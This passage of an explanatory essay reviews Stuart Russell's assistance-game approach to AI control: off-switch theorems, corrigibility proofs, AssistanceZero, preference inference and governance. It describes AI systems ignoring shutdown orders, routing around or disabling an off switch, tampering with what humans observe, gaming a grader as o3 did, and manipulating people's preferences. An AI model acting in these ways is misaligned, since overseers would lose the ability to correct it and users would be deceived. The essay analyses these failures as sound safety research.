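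Russell's answer is that the robot should never rule anything out in advance. When Harriet's choices make no sense given what the robot knows about, it should infer that she cares about something else and try to work out what. Russell knew of no working robot that did this, though he thought the general idea fitted current thinking about machine learning.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already explained why this is hard to rely on. In his example, a robot has a 10 percent chance of a sign error in its reward function, so that it sometimes counts a loss as a gain. In half of those cases, the error leads it to do something that loses the human 50, and it ignores her order to shut down because it calculates that she must be making a mistake. This happens 5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, while the most she can gain from the game is 2, so she would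 be better off without the robot whatever she does.

Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown order, and the human could now earn 0.9 on average. That no longer held when he added a route around the place where the human could press the button, because a faulty robot would take it. He argued for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it works even when the rest of the system is wrong, and for a system with no incentive to remove the module. He thought this could probably fit within an assistance game. He also pointed out that any robot will have to rule some possibilities out, because no computer can reason over every possible world and every possible set of values. Designers will have to use approximations, and a shutdown button is there in case one of them is wrong.

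The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, makes a related objection called "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The only human preference the AI is uncertain about is the color.

An AI with better options than asking may also stop deferring much sooner. Suppose the hotel robot can disable its switch, read all of Harriet's old hotel reviews and work out exactly what the booking is worth to her. That plan is worth 18, the same as waiting for a perfect Harriet and more than waiting for a real one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed this possibility as an important limitation of their model.

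If the robot is right about Harriet, she loses nothing by this. She gets good hotels, much as a toddler gets to preschool. But people mostly need an off switch when the robot is wrong in a way it cannot detect, and its incentive to leave the switch alone depends on the same calculations that have gone wrong. I think this is the most serious objection to relying on the off-switch theorem for safety. Russell's reply works for a robot that is ignorant of something it knows how to consider, but not yet for a badly built one.

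### When the robot knows more

The original game also assumes that Harriet knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, removed that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows whether its code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

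| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the best the person can do is refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and to ask only about new code. This plan is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and they have the same goals.

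If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that whenever one player knows everything the other does, that player can safely make all the decisions. When neither player does, even giving the human more information or allowing limited communication can make the AI defer less. This complicates Russell's program, because an AI much more capable than people will probably know much that they don't and may be unable to explain all of it.

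*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent simply maximizes its expected total reward, no single reward function can guarantee a full list of shutdown-related properties in every situation of a broad class. The paper proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for resisting shutdown. Carey's worry applies to this approach too, because engineers still have to implement the top-priority reward correctly.

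### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In the game, a human builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

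A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The best of several modified versions built 7 percent of the house. One modification rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from building.

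AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the winning condition, but an assistant isn't given the goal or the human's next action, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both and uses the predictions in its search. In the same test as PPO, it built 27 percent of the house.

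The assistant also needs a simulated human to practice with. To build one, the researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and gave it some planning ability. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in roughly the way companies train language models. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next, and the other learned the same thing and then learned to imitate an expert helper.

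| Assistant | Share of house the assistant built | Actions the simulated human needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the rest itself.

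This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a useful scale, which was in serious doubt, but it provides little evidence about control. The assistant had no off switch. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was about as good as a prior can be, and the experiment did not test the wrong priors that make Carey's robot fail.

### Compared with training on feedback

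In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, and a second model learns from their choices how to score new ones. This training rewards the chatbot for winning approval, whereas a machine in an assistance game treats approval only as evidence about what the person wants.

Suppose a programmer glances at some code, misses a bug and approves it. Under RLHF the bug doesn't lower the code's reward, so training favors code that looks right. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training a coding assistant in an assistance game where the goal is a set of tests that the simulated user can't see. The assistant would then be rewarded for finding the bug even if the user never noticed it. It would also have a reason to ask what the user meant, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation, while RLHF typically compares single replies.

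Their experiment doesn't show that this would beat RLHF. They left out a full RLHF baseline because it was hard to apply to the game. Raters would have had to judge, for example, whether a single step left was more helpful than a step up.

The claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive also needs qualifying. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, even in an ideal assistance game, an AI can gain by tampering with what the human observes if the human can't see everything. Training a language model this way also still requires someone to supply the hidden tests, or a second model to judge whether the task was done. Reinforcement learning taught OpenAI's o3 to satisfy its grader, and it could presumably teach a model to satisfy this judge too.

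## The audience's questions and the difficulty of human preferences

The questions from Google's staff are unknown because no recording of the talk was available. But when Lucas Perry interviewed Russell for the Future of Life Institute podcast in October 2019, he asked several questions that an audience of engineers might well have asked.

One audience question was whether the problem goes away if people build only "tool AI", narrow systems that each do one job. Russell doubted it for two reasons. First, narrow projects produce general methods. LeCun was building a system to read checks when he invented convolutional neural networks, and the same kind of technique later largely solved speech recognition and machine translation. Second, a useful tool often has to perceive its surroundings and choose what to do, which makes it an agent. One example is a household robot that looks after the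 dog while its owner is out. The second reason is stronger. LeCun's check reader was harmless, so its history shows that research doesn't stay narrow, not that narrow systems are dangerous.

The interviewer in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell* asked why it isn't as simple as finding the "human utility function" and satisfying it. Part of the answer, as Russell told Perry, is that people don't know their own preferences. He had never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he could not say how he ranked a future with durian. This complicates the off-switch game, whose proof assumes that Harriet knows what every action is worth to her. If the robot proposes durian for dinner and has studied people with similar tastes, it may predict better than she can whether she will like it.

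The machine therefore has to learn from behavior, and Russell counts nearly everything as behavior, including books, films and a refusal to answer a question. Requests count too, as in the airport example. His late colleague Bob Wilensky built the Unix Consultant, a program that helped people use their computers. Deleting every file would have satisfied a user's request for more disk space, but the program had to account for the user probably wanting to keep most of the files.

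### Acting against one's own preferences

When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, he played losing moves. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, Russell said, the machine has to account for his limitations when it interprets his moves. But it also has to learn about those limitations from what he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. Her policy π, meaning what she does in every situation, is the result:

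p(R) = π

The machine observes only π. Suppose a student watches television every evening instead of writing her thesis. At least three explanations fit:

| Utility of television | Utility of the thesis | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Does what she prefers |
| 0 | 1 | Does the opposite of what she prefers |
| 0 | 0 | Turns on the television whatever she prefers |

A robot that believes the first explanation might buy her a bigger screen, and one that believes the second might hide the remote. Watching her for another year won't help, because both explanations predict what she does each evening equally well. If the robot starts out thinking they are equally likely, it will still think so afterward. Asking her won't help either, since her answer is also behavior the robot has to interpret, and someone who reliably does the opposite of what she wants might also say the opposite.

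Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation in cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing the two takes little more than a pair of minus signs, so the reversed explanation of the student is about as simple as the original. The explanation that she doesn't care about anything is simpler still, because it needs hardly more than a record of what she does. A realistic account is longer because it has to include how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

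Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the reversed and the trivial explanations are about this simple in any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that a realistic account must be more complicated, though they support this well. They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot get from observation. In an assistance game, these assumptions enter through the robot's model of human behavior, P(aᴴ | θ).

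When Perry raised this work, Russell replied that Garry Kasparov could logically have wanted to lose every chess game but been so bad at losing that he became world champion. His apparent joy at winning would then have been misery, expressed wrongly. But Russell argued that if a player resigns whenever he can give checkmate in one move, saying he wants to win makes the word "preference" meaningless. He therefore assumes "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Somebody who takes a $1,000 bill instead of a lump of coal prefers the money, and a machine can start with easy choices like this and work toward harder ones.

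Russell said that he and Armstrong did not "radically disagree", and he was right, because minimal rationality is itself a normative assumption. The assumption deals with the reversed Kasparov, but it is less useful for the student who chooses television over her thesis. That choice takes no calculation, so the assumption implies that she prefers television, even if she regrets it every morning. Russell lists weakness of will as one way people fall short of rationality, so he needs another rule to recognize it.

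People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share such rules. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

A machine also has to know which options a person was considering. Russell pointed out that he could have taken out his phone and traded stocks during the interview. He kept talking because he had agreed to do the podcast, and he had agreed because he had written a book, and so on up a hierarchy of commitments. A machine that ignored this hierarchy might conclude that he disliked stocks.

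### Combining many people's preferences

Russell told Perry that the version with one machine and one human was "relatively straightforward to solve", which seems optimistic given the student. With many people, the machine also has to trade off their preferences against one another.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a famous answer. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for someone else. Harsanyi showed that when people agree about how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed:

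w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) dropped the assumption that people share the same beliefs and found that the weights then have to change. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they haven't seen. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90 percent sure it is red and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green.

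If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it gives Alice the whole cake if the cake is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob, so they both prefer this plan. A robot with fixed weights would not carry it out. With equal weights of 0.5, for example, it values half a cake each at 20 and a whole cake for one person at 15, so it always splits the cake.

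The robot gets the better plan by multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot then sees. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now counts nine times as much as Bob and gets the cake. If they disagreed in the same way about a second cake and she was right again, she would count 81 times as much.

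Critch and Russell hoped this would make sharing an AI system more attractive, so that two nations might own one together instead of racing to build their own. Each side signs because it expects to win the bet, but once the robot sees the cake, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Over many years, a machine that was supposed to serve everyone could end up serving mainly the people who predict best. People who were badly informed through no fault of their own might be among those who lose influence.

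The paper acknowledges that the arrangement works only if the loser keeps to it. It also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, many people would change their minds if they learned that someone else was 90 percent sure of the opposite, so they would have less to bet on.

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A robot that always gives Alice the whole cake is Pareto-optimal too, because any change would make her worse off. The weights also have to convert Alice's units of utility into Bob's, since each person's scale is arbitrary. According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Russell was still asking at an Oxford colloquium in February 2025 whether a machine should attend to its designer, its user, everybody or some weighted combination, and how much future generations should count.

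Some people also want others to suffer. Suppose Alice hates Bob, and humiliating him would leave him 10 units worse off and her 20 better off. If the machine gives their preferences equal weight, it should humiliate him. Russell proposes that machines disregard preferences for other people's suffering, so that Alice's gain no longer counts and only Bob's loss does. Most people would probably welcome this, but it is a moral judgment that Russell adds, and the machine could not have learned it just by observing what people want. The rule is also hard to apply, because a victim who wants her attacker in prison might want him to suffer or might want to be safe, and she could behave the same way in either case.

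### Preferences that change

The basic assistance game assumes that the human's preferences, θ, are fixed. If a woman hated olives at 15 and loves them at 30, a robot relying on this assumption would treat the change as conflicting evidence and might conclude that she is lukewarm about olives. Designers could let θ describe how her tastes develop, but they would still have to decide which of her tastes the robot should serve.

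Chatbots have a cruder version of this problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods record raters' preferences only when a company collects the data. The finished model relies on that "static snapshot" while its users and the world change. A machine that kept learning could avoid this, but it could also change the preferences it was learning about, as Russell believes social media algorithms have done.

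Suppose Harriet wants to sail around the world. With years of work, the robot could satisfy her preferences to a level of 60 out of 100. Or it could gradually persuade her that she really wants a comfortable armchair, and reach 95. If the robot counts the preferences she ends up with, it will choose the armchair, but if it counts only her current ones, it has a reason to keep her from any book or friend that might change her mind.

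Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a way to define manipulation. A machine may be overriding a person's preferences when it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly by her own standards. But to apply this definition, the machine must know her standards, which it cannot learn from behavior alone, according to their theorem. Cheng reports that in 2025 Russell was still asking whether AI systems should respect preferences that others have manipulated for their own benefit.

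Russell's definition of preferences helps somewhat, because it covers whole futures. Harriet can prefer a future in which she tries to sail and fails to one in which a machine talks her out of trying. Perry suggested that once machines were certain enough about what people want, it would be unethical for humans to stay in charge. Russell replied that autonomy is part of what people want. Machines might reduce crime and improve health, but people might still be worse off for letting them govern.

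Perry thought autonomy might matter only as a means to other things. If so, a machine that supplied them directly would remove most of the reason to value autonomy. If people value autonomy for its own sake, the machine has to learn this and give it the right weight. Russell warned that a machine that got the weight wrong could take people's autonomy away so gradually that they might not notice.

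People might also give it up voluntarily, which Russell calls enfeeblement. He estimated that about 100 billion people have lived and that each spent around ten years learning, so keeping civilization going has taken about a trillion person-years of learning. Once machines can run everything, people lose much of their incentive to make that effort. A machine that understood its owner's long-term interests might tell her to tie her own shoelaces, but she might order it to tie them. Like the robot with the student, it would have to decide whether her behavior shows what she wants. Russell thought the solution would have to be partly cultural, but said he did not yet understand how it would work.

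### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI, partly because some values may be impossible to compare on a single scale. Suppose a woman cannot decide whether to become a clarinetist or a lawyer. If the two careers had exactly the same utility for her, an extra $100 a year as a lawyer would make her choose law, but it obviously wouldn't. She doesn't prefer one career to the other, but she doesn't value them equally either, and a single number for each career cannot represent this.

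Another objection is that a preference leaves out much of the meaning of the value behind it. If someone chooses one employer over another, the choice doesn't show whether she thought the first was fairer or just closer to home, and a machine would need to know her reason to predict what she would want in other situations. The paper also disputes that rational agents must maximize expected utility, and notes that expected utility theory doesn't settle which preferences are morally acceptable, since a sadist with consistent preferences meets its requirements.

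The paper instead proposes aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. People already hold doctors and accountants to professional standards, and a good accountant doesn't need to know how her clients rank all possible futures. This also seems a better description of how companies train chatbots. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* explains, a rater who picks the better of two answers is judging what makes a good answer of that kind, which may have little to do with what the eventual user wants.

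Russell could reasonably reply that people would have to write the standards and would leave things out. An accountant can fill the gaps because she shares most of her clients' values and cannot overpower them, but neither might be true of a superintelligent machine. If the machine treated the standards as a fixed objective, it would again fit the standard model.

He could also reply that people's preferences include fairness and honest accounting, so role standards might be a good way to satisfy preferences. This reply is less convincing because it stretches "preferences" to cover everything anyone could care about, which leaves an engineer with little idea of what to measure. The clarinetist is also a problem for Russell, since his machines compare expected utilities. A machine could leave the decision to her, but not for the reason it defers in the off-switch game, since she doesn't know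 the answer either.

Negotiated standards don't avoid disagreement either. The stakeholders will want different things, and somebody has to decide who counts as a stakeholder and how much say each one gets.

### Who decides, and what about misuse?

On 10 September 2020, according to CHAI, the American Political Science Association held a session on the book at its annual conference. *Stuart Russell Human Compatible AI Roundtable* names three critics who responded to Russell: Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford; Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. The event summary does not record what each argued, but Russell's theorems clearly do not address two political questions: who decides whom a machine serves, and what stops people from building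 a different kind of machine.

An assistance game assumes that somebody has already decided which human the machine serves. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Russell for its podcast, suggested that the harder problems "may end up being social and political". If everyone had an AI smarter than any person, how would people resolve conflicts with one another and with one another's machines? Two neighbors who wanted the same piece of land would still disagree, and each would have a far more capable advocate. Harsanyi's formula could divide the land if both accepted a shared machine and the weight it gave to each neighbor's preferences, but the neighbor with the better machine would have little reason to accept.

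Russell told the Future of Life Institute that misuse is like malware but much worse, because someone could take the general-purpose parts of a safe system and put them into one without "a safety catch". Some people expect a well-behaved superintelligence to stop such projects before they succeed. Russell did not find this reassuring. It would also mean trusting one machine to police everyone else's.

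Russell wanted an international response, including policing, and a software industry that was used to regulation. He suggested that an AI system should have to pass safety checks before going on the internet, as an app does before it enters an app store, but admitted that he did not know what the safety rules should be. He also wanted an almost universal ban on machines impersonating humans. California already had a ban, but it applied mainly to persuading voters.

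In a November 2020 keynote, Russell called for basic rights to "mental security" to counter deliberate and destructive misuse, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Speaks at Governance Of and By Digital Technology Conference* (2020). Such rights might protect people from manipulation by a machine that works exactly as its owner wants.
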